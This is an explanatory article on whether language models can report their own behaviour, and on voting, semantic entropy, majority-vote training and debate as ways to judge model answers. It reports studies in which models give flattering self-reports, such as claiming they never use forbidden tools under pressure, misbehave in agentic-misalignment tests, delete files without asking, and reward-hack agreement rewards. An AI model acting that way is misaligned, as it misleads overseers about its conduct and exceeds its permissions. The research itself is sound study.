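| The model, from a general description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
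| The model, choosing which of two situations makes it likelier to act | +0.22 |
| The model, reading its own measured history | +0.19 |
| Another model, reading the same history | +0.28 |
| The model, seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, seeing the exact items but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

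Plain self-reports were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B said it would never give in to a user on any subject. Showing models the test items helped, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about the model itself (paired difference −0.03, 95 percent interval −0.10 to +0.03). The models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27).

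This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to one model. Let r be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The specific share is

1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for knowledge questions, because models do poorly on the same subjects, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A model had a great deal to know about itself on that evaluation, but its self-reports scored only +0.01 when it was given a description and +0.11 when it was given the items. Part of the difficulty may have been forecasting the rest of a long interaction, since the items showed only the start.

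In the comparison of history readers, the outside reader was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better at extrapolating from figures than some of the models it was compared with. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own history and those of the other five, on five evaluations. The models scored +0.24 on their own histories and +0.25 on the others', so having produced a history gave them no advantage in reading it.

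The predictions may contain some self-specific information. After accounting for the average behaviour of other models, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with a model's behaviour, mainly on demographic bias and giving in to users. But some of this could come from reading the items well, which an outsider could also do. The frontier models did no better than the smaller ones at plain self-report, though the interval (−0.12 to +0.17) doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

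#### A flattering first person

Models gave more favourable estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they estimated their own rates as 15 percentage points lower than those of agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but the direction is consistent.

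The lower figure was sometimes the more accurate one. On the exam that rewarded wrong answers, models underestimated themselves by only 2 points and overestimated agents in general by 31. But when asked about using forbidden tools under pressure, every model the researchers could score said it never would, which was 42 points too low on average. An assistant's assurance that it never deletes files without asking deserves similar caution.

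#### Samples from invented scenarios

Blandfort and Pawar also tried watching the models instead of asking them. GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scenarios for most conditions from a general description, and each model played each scenario twice. The resulting rates correlated with behaviour in the real evaluations at only +0.14, which was worse than asking about the exact items. The exception was agentic misalignment, where the correlation was +0.56, the highest of any method on that evaluation.

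Giving the scenario writer the real test items didn't help overall (+0.11), and on agentic misalignment the correlation fell to +0.27. The writer copied the format, a session with an email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. The scenarios it wrote from the general description had gone straight to the decision.

This is a warning about where samples come from, not about sampling, since the real behaviour that every method tried to predict was also measured by counting outcomes over repeated runs. For the office assistant, ten runs on a copy of the user's folder would be much better evidence than fifty on folders that another model invented.

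### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no", a habit that varies between models. All four became better at predicting it. But the training also changed the habit, by 0.27 on average in Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.04 to 0.12 in the other three, so Llama had partly learned to describe how it behaved before this training.

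A developer can measure the behaviour again and repeat the training, but each round may change the behaviour again. A model's self-description is reliable only when it matches the model's behaviour. Gemma 4 31B, whose habit shifted by only 0.05, came close to this after one round.

They also repeated Binder's kind of training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The results for the three other models were similar.

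Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about what it will say next, so training only has to connect that information to the report. But no single computation contains a rate across many situations, which exists only in how the weights respond to each of them. If that is right, training can teach the model the rate as a fact, like the population of a city, but can't give it a way to look the rate up. The researchers didn't examine activations, so this remains a hypothesis.

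### What a model can know without its record

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The positive results cover a few kinds of fact. After training, some models can predict features of their own short answer to a prompt in their context, sometimes including how likely they are to give each answer. Some can partly predict which side of a dilemma they will choose, and a few can sometimes detect that something has disturbed their activations.

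Models can also describe some habits they have recently learned in training. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice using randomly chosen weights. The models then accurately reported those weights, which nobody could have guessed from general knowledge about AI. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, rather than observing their own decisions as they made them.

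The question "How often do you ask before deleting files?" falls mostly outside these cases. It covers many folders and requests, and the answer in any one of them may depend on a long series of steps. A narrower question is more likely to fall within them. If the model has the exact request and folder in its context, and the choice depends on the first few words of its reply, those words' probabilities are available in a single computation. Binder's results suggest that a model could learn to report these probabilities, though nobody in these studies tested it on this kind of decision.

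To learn how a model behaves across many runs, a developer needs transcripts of those runs. The developer can give them to another model, or to a program that counts the deletions, and should choose whichever proves most accurate. A run of the same model could also read them and report "I delete files without asking in about three runs of ten," but an outsider could report this just as accurately and would have less reason to favour the model's own text. An assistant that can start its own copies does have a practical advantage over an outsider who can't run the model, because it can collect the transcripts.

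## Counting the samples: what agreement shows and what it does not

A system that has collected answers from its own copies can count how many agree. Developers use this agreement to judge three different things: which answer the model tends to give, how confident it is, and whether the answer is correct.

The count is direct evidence only of how often the model gives an answer. When seven of ten runs of Qwen2.5 72B named the A65 as the road through Preston and Harrogate, that was evidence that the model gives this answer about 70 percent of the time under those settings. Treating 0.7 as the model's credence requires the link between proportions and credences that Keeling and Street found missing. Agreement between runs also doesn't make the answer correct, and the A65 is the wrong road.

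### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method of voting. It has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample many outputs at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and ignore the reasoning.
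4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If a_i is the final answer of run i, the method returns the answer a with the largest value of

Σ_i 1(a_i = a),

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if run i gave the answer a and 0 if it didn't.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model calculates how much a woman makes by selling her leftover eggs. Two outputs use different reasoning but both reach $18, while a third contains a mistake and reaches another figure, so the vote returns $18. They suggest the method works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

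With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The much weaker UL2 20B improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that output scored 74.1 percent, no better than a plain count, because the model gave similar probabilities to its good and bad solutions. The count therefore contained information about correctness that the probabilities of individual solutions did not.

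### Semantic entropy

A vote needs answers that a program can match. That is easy with "$18", but two copies may tell the owner of a temp folder "Yes, you can remove those" and "They're safe to delete", which mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group such answers before measuring how much they vary. A language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The spread over groups is then

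SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of an answer in group c. The simplest version of the method estimates P(c) as the share of samples in the group.

Suppose ten copies answer the question about the folder in ten different wordings, seven meaning that the files are safe and three that they are not. A program that compared only the wording would find ten different answers and an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. After grouping, the entropy is

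−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. It is 0.61 whether seven answers are "safe" and three are "not safe" or the reverse, so a user needs to see the groups as well as the entropy.

Deciding what counts as the same answer takes some judgment. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

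Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could easily have produced a different one. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. Like Cacioli, they scored each method on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second method, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true", averaged 0.698.

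The measure can't detect an error that every copy repeats, because the entropy is then zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as common in larger models, and that four kinds of error detection method had trouble detecting them.

### What a larger vote changes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run gives the right one with probability p. If an odd number m of independent runs vote, the right answer wins with probability

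Σ_{k > m/2} C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Here are some values:

| Number of runs | Right answer has probability 0.7 | Right answer has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Adding runs makes the more common answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it is true. In the cases in the right-hand column, a user is more likely to get the true answer by asking once than by taking a vote.

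Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to jurors who judge independently and are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If it is below one half, the chance approaches 0.

Copies given the same context meet the independence condition better than most juries do, because none of them sees another's answer. But the policy gives them all the same p, so a new copy is only one more draw from the same probabilities, while a new juror may have noticed something the others missed. When the common answer is wrong, the theorem predicts that consulting more copies will make the result less likely to be right.

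A developer also can't apply the theorem to a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 0.9 on 70 of them and 0.2 on the other 30. A single run gets 69 percent right on average. If 25 people voted independently, each with a 69 percent chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. A majority vote among 25 copies of the model is right only 70 percent of the time, because it gets nearly all of the 70 questions right and nearly all of the other 30 wrong.

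*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. One is sampling noise, where the vote misses the model's most common answer. If p differs from one half by γ, the probability of this over m runs is at most e^(−2mγ²). With γ = 0.1, that is at most 0.61 for 25 runs and 0.000000002 for 1,000. The other source is that the most common answer is itself wrong, and adding runs doesn't reduce this error. Without outside information, a system generally can't tell that this has happened, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

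Voting picks the right answer more often when wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the right answer wins a vote among 25 samples about 90 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. Mistakes in arithmetic can produce many different numbers, which helps explain why self-consistency did so well on mathematics. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so every error is a vote for it.

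A majority vote about the assistant's own habits also hides how much its behavior varies between runs. If 70 percent of runs ask before deleting files, a vote of 25 runs will return "I ask first" about 98 percent of the time. A developer who repeated the vote every week would get the same answer almost every week, while the assistant went on deleting files without asking in 30 percent of runs.

### How often agreement is right

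*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 samples to test how well agreement indicates correctness. For a graduate course, 53 people ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, 50 times per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer.

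Answers with higher agreement were more likely to be correct in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. A correlation of 0 would mean that agreement gave no indication of correctness.

On GPQA, samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed with each other more than samples from GPT-4.1 mini did (0.89 against 0.82 on average), but the full model's majority answers were right slightly less often (48 percent against 52). In 77 percent of the full model's question results, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases (95 percent interval 40 to 56).

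Some of this agreement reflected the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, mini's majority chose the same content only 35 percent of the time. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Ding also warns that a few of the answer keys may be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often current models are wrong. But an exploratory check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of 48 GPQA questions, and was wrong on 36 percent of the questions where it reached that level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it less often, but was wrong on 20 percent of the questions where it did.

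Asking a different company's model didn't remove the shared errors either. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times. If each had chosen independently, following its own preferences among the wrong options, they would have matched on about 38 percent, or five questions.

#### Agreement against other signals

Ding compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. For stated confidence, the model rated its answer from 0 to 100 in ten runs. For self-rated truth, the model judged whether its most common answer was true, and Ding recorded the probability that its next token was "True". The gap in the last column is the average difference between the signal and the actual share of correct answers, so lower is better.

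| Signal | Correlation with being right | 95 percent interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Self-rated truth | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Combination | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.55 | 0.13 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily change with other questions, and Ding could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50. The results don't justify relying on any of these signals alone.

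In larger comparisons on factual questions, agreement does better than other measures of confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, drew 20 samples per question from three open models and found that agreement among the samples tracked correctness better than stated confidence or token probabilities did. The models were still overconfident, because their answers agreed more often than they were correct.

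How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the questions. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested models' ratings of whether their own answers were true, using school science questions and TruthfulQA, which is designed to expose common misconceptions. Qwen 7B's ratings put right answers above wrong ones 89 percent of the time on the science questions but only 67 percent on TruthfulQA. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the TruthfulQA figure was 49 percent, about the same as guessing. Phalod didn't measure agreement, but self-rating seems weak on the kind of error that agreement also misses.

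Combining the signals can help because they partly measure different things. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested Qwen3 8B on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each. The answer the model was most likely to produce matched the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 questions.

Their method also corrects for a model's tendency to accept whatever claim it is shown. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 percent confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. The method divides each figure by their total, which gives 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, and then averages this with the share of samples that gave the answer. If four of ten samples said 1980, the result would be 0.45. With ten calls to the model, the method gave better-calibrated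 confidence than counting 100 samples.

Ni and colleagues found a way to avoid sampling each time. They trained a small addition to each model to predict, from the question alone, what share of samples would agree with the model's greedy answer. This training needs no answer key. They then adjusted the prediction using 1,000 questions with checked answers, and it tracked correctness about 98 percent as well as a predictor trained on more than 560,000 checked questions. A single run can therefore predict how much the copies would agree, though it gives one number and not a frequency report.

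Agreement is also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answers were no less accurate.

### Guessing twice

People can also become more accurate by averaging two of their own answers to a question. Vul and Pashler tested this in a 2008 experiment, which *Measuring the crowd within again* set out to replicate. They asked people to estimate the answers to eight general knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging helped more in a second group, who gave their second guesses three weeks later.

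A simple model of error explains why waiting helps. Suppose each guess equals the truth plus a constant bias b and a random error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the two random errors. The average of the guesses has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²(1 + r) / 2.

If b and σ are both 10, one guess has an expected squared error of 200. Averaging it with an immediate second guess, where r might be 0.8, reduces the error to 190. If the person has forgotten the first guess and r falls to 0, averaging reduces the error to 150.

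Copies of a model have no memory of each other's guesses, so they can start with the independence that the delayed guessers were trying to get. Averaging the guesses of a hundred independent copies would bring the expected squared error down to 101, but no number of copies could bring it below 100, because they all have the same bias.

Averaging can also produce a correct answer that nobody gave, whereas a vote always returns an answer that some copy gave. If one person guesses 30 and later 50, and the truth is 40, the average is right although neither guess was. Answers to a question such as which road passes through Preston and Harrogate can't be averaged, so the right answer wins only if it is the most common one.

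### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can go further and train a model to give the answer its copies prefer. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores usually depend on an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the key with a vote. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 outputs for a question, takes their most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each output with that answer and 0 to the rest. It then trains the model on 32 of the outputs and repeats the process.

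Training raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, but its GPQA score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. In a test with a smaller model, single answers after training scored more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote. The majority votes also improved during training, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its original majority answers.

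This can work even when votes are often wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Of ten copies, one answers 12, three answer 15, and the other six give six different wrong numbers. Because 15 wins the vote, the three copies that chose it earn a reward they shouldn't, and the copy that answered 12 misses one it should get. But the other six correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong vote a "lucky hit".

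This protection disappears when the copies share an error. If six copies answer 15 and four correctly answer 12, the vote for 15 makes all ten rewards wrong, and training then strengthens the error. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer. A wrong answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.75 after one round, 0.86 after two and 0.92 after three. The right answer's chance of winning a vote among 25 copies falls from 15 percent to 0.3 percent after the first round, so it has little chance to recover.

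Lin, Kuai and colleagues observed a similar loss when they followed individual problems during training (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models could already solve 44.5 percent of the problems, and training mainly made them do so more reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7 percent that they couldn't solve before, and got worse at 21.6 percent. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up failing or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58 percent of votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

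Llama got worse at 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but its average accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent because it became more reliable on others. Stronger models got worse at fewer problems, with Qwen3 4B declining on only 0.8 percent.

Longer training can also lower average accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy on new questions eventually collapsed while the reward for agreement rose to its maximum. The paper calls this reward hacking, because the model had learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was true. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same pattern across methods that reward a model's own confidence or agreement, though strengthening an error on one problem could still improve answers to others. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the researchers used an answer key to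 exclude wrong majority answers from training. Performance then stayed stable, which is good evidence that those answers cause the collapse.

A developer without an answer key can watch for warning signs. Lin and colleagues track how often the winning answer changes between training steps. Frequent changes mean the vote is unsettled, and they become less frequent before accuracy falls. Their method gives less weight to unstable votes, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where a contested vote has settled. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score across four sets of problems from 42.3 percent with ordinary majority training to 45.5 percent. But it may miss an error that wins the vote from the start, because the winning answer then never changes.

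An outside check can catch some of those errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities became much more common as problems got harder. It used a software tool to check answers and gave verified answers more weight in the vote. The tool's results add information that more copies could not provide, because it doesn't come from the model's own probabilities.

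## Letting copies argue and criticise: debate and self-critique

A vote counts only the conclusion of each answer. If seven copies name the A65 as the road through Preston and Harrogate and three name the A59, the A65 wins, even if one of the three can list the towns along the A59 and none of the seven can give a reason. Reasons can affect the result only if the copies or a judge read them.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In one, two copies try to convince a judge. In the other, several copies read one another's answers and revise their own, without a judge.

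### Arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate before a judge as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to assess directly. Two copies of a system answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Because only one copy can win, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

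"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only about the passport, not about beaches or the weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. The idea is that both sides always pick their strongest reply, so the argument they have is evidence about the ones they could have had. Similarly, someone who knows only how to score a game of Go can learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching them play.

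Short debates can settle large questions in theory. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a huge number, and must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and so on, until they disagree about a single number that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that ideal debaters could settle any question in the class PSPACE this way, which covers everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

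The same trick could check a frequency report. Alice claims that the office assistant asked permission in 700 of 1,000 transcripts, Bob disputes the count, and after about ten splits the judge has one transcript to read. But this works only because the transcripts exist and the judge can read them. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Two copies arguing about how often the assistant asks permission would have the same problem if they had no transcripts to point to.

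The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this in a toy setting, with an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Accuracy fell to 74.4 percent when the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start. The game favours honesty in one important respect, because debaters can reveal misleading pixels but can't make false claims, as they could in words. The researchers also worried that human judges might side with whatever they already believed.

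Early debate experiments with text gave mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a team that found a benefit in 2023 gave three reasons why its results differed from earlier work by Parrish and colleagues: its debates were longer, its judges couldn't read the story under discussion, and its judges could question the debaters. The 2024 study also hid the story from the judge, and found that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate.

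Winning such a debate is some evidence that an answer is true, because the answer has survived attack by an opponent as capable as its defender. It is much weaker evidence that the model believes the answer. The 2024 study made its models argue for right and wrong answers equally often. In Irving's version the copies choose their answers and may choose the same one, and the hope is that training makes honesty the winning strategy. If it did, the debate would be unnecessary after training, because the opening answer would already be honest.

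### Reading one another's answers

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the version of debate without a judge in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies answer a question separately. Each is then shown the others' answers and asked to update its own, using them as additional advice, and the cycle repeats.

One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy makes an algebra mistake and answers 225, while another correctly answers 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy accepts the second's figure for the rubies but still miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It corrects its answer to 595 in the next round.

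Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. These are percentages of correct answers, or of correct facts for the biographies:

| | One copy | One copy revising its own answer | Vote of three | Three copies after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
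| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |

In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which cannot happen when the copies only vote on their starting answers.

The final answer of a debate is evidence of where a group of copies settles, and they settle partly because they are inclined to agree. Du and colleagues found the copies "agreeable" and suggest that training on human preferences may be the cause. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers, so the result depends partly on the prompt's wording, much as a count of sampled answers depends on the sampling temperature.

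Reaching agreement also removes information. In the biographies, copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of, and then left them out. If three copies name three different universities for a scientist, the final version may mention none. This makes the biography more accurate, but it omits the disagreement, which is the most useful part of the data for someone who wanted a frequency report.

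### Why the average may not move

Copies that debate and then vote benefit from the vote as well as the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separate the two effects in *Debate or Vote* and prove that, in a simple model of how copies update their beliefs, debate does not change the expected belief in the right answer.

Their model treats each copy like a bag of coloured balls. Suppose there are five copies, and each bag holds three balls for the A59, which is correct, and seven for the A65. A copy gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the bag, so it says "the A59" with probability 0.3. (Formally, the copy first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 3 and 7, then draws its answer from those, which gives the same overall chance.) Every copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one ball to its bag for each.

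Let p be a copy's belief in the right answer before the round, S the number of balls in its bag, N the number of copies, and c the number of copies that give the right answer. The new belief is

p′ = (S·p + c) / (S + N).

Each copy gives the right answer with probability p, so c is N·p on average. Therefore

E[p′] = (S·p + N·p) / (S + N) = p.

In any particular debate the belief does move. If no copy names the A59, it falls from 0.30 to 3/15, or 0.20. If two copies name it, it rises to 0.33, and if all five do, to 0.53. But the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, is still 0.30. The same argument applies to every later round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

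The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads. This holds if all copies start with the same bag and read every answer, but it can fail when copies are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours' answers. The proof depends more on the second assumption, which is that a copy adds one ball for each answer it reads, however good or bad the reasoning behind it, so details such as the towns along the A59 have no effect.

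A vote raises accuracy when the right answer is the most common one, so Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the gain in accuracy comes from the vote. In the A59 case, where the wrong answer is more common, the vote lowers accuracy, and debate on average doesn't reverse the loss.

Debate can even weaken a vote that follows it. If the bags start with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, a vote of five copies picks the right answer 83.7 percent of the time. If the copies read one another's answers once before voting, this falls to 82.6 percent. Each copy's expected belief is still 0.7, but all five bags now contain the same first-round answers, lucky or unlucky, so the copies' errors are more likely to coincide.

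### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

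A few questions account for much of the gap. More than two-thirds of Qwen's overall deficit comes from arithmetic, where its accuracy was 99 percent with a plain vote and 67 percent after five rounds of debate. On commonsense questions, accuracy was higher after two rounds of debate (85.7 percent) than with a vote (83.0 percent). The results support the claim that debate is no better than voting on average more strongly than the claim that debate never helps.

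The theorem concerns individual copies, so their average accuracy from round to round tests it more directly. That average stayed mostly flat, but Qwen's fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic over five rounds, and Llama's rose from 63.4 to 69.8 percent on arithmetic after one. Real copies can therefore depart from the bag-of-balls model in either direction.

Du and colleagues found that debate clearly outperformed voting, but part of that advantage was probably that debate led copies to write their answers in a form the scoring program could read. With Du's method of extracting the final figure from a response, Qwen scored 75.3 percent on school mathematics after debate and 67.0 percent with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to state their answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0.

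### How debate can beat a vote

If debate leaves the average unchanged because right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, it should help whenever right answers are more persuasive. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the answer key to freeze any copy that had reached the right answer, so that its peers could no longer change it. This raised Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0 to 68.3 percent. They also tried a method that needs no key, telling copies to keep their answer if it matched the majority. This undid much of the damage from debate, but the average score was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

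Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare Choi's theorem with a rival one by Hu and colleagues. In Hu's model, copies treat each answer as evidence about an underlying concept, and a first answer that clearly fits the truth makes later answers more likely to be right. The theorems are compatible because Choi assumes that copies count answers, whereas Hu assumes that they can recognise a good one. Yoa and colleagues therefore suggest starting with one copy and consulting others only when its token probabilities indicate doubt.

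Copies can recognise a right answer only if one of them has proposed it. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to be as varied as possible. This raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's debates that began with at least one right answer from 79 to 91 percent. The method changes the starting answers but not how the copies update them, so the theorem still holds from the first round onwards.

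Choosing varied answers also means the starting set can't be used to estimate how often the system gives each answer. Suppose eight of the ten answers name the A65, one names the A59 and one says no such road exists. The five chosen answers would include both rare ones, so the A59's share would double from 10 to 20 percent.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the updating. They trained copies to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer, and to take the others' confidence into account. In the bag model, a copy would add more balls for a confident answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones. Here are some of Qwen's results, in percent:

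| | Vote | Ordinary debate | Varied start, trained without confidence | Varied start, trained with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 54.8 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33.5 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 76.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 76.9 |

The third column comes from a control in which copies learned to pick the best answer from a debate but exchanged no confidence figures. Sharing those figures raised the score by another one or two points, so most of the improvement on formal logic came from something else.

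Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added a term for judgment to the bag model. After reading the answers, each copy adds some extra balls according to its own assessment of the arguments, which they call private critique. If it adds m balls, a copy with no insight would put m·p of them on the right answer on average. Let δ be the number it adds beyond that. With one ball for each answer it reads, the expected belief becomes

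E[p′] = p + δ / (S + m + N).

Suppose a copy with three of its ten balls on the A59 adds two more after weighing the arguments, and on average puts 1.2 of them on the A59. By chance alone, 0.6 would go there, so δ is 0.6. With five copies, the expected belief rises by 0.6/17, from 0.30 to about 0.335. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to Choi's theorem. If bad arguments persuade the copy, δ is negative and debate does harm.

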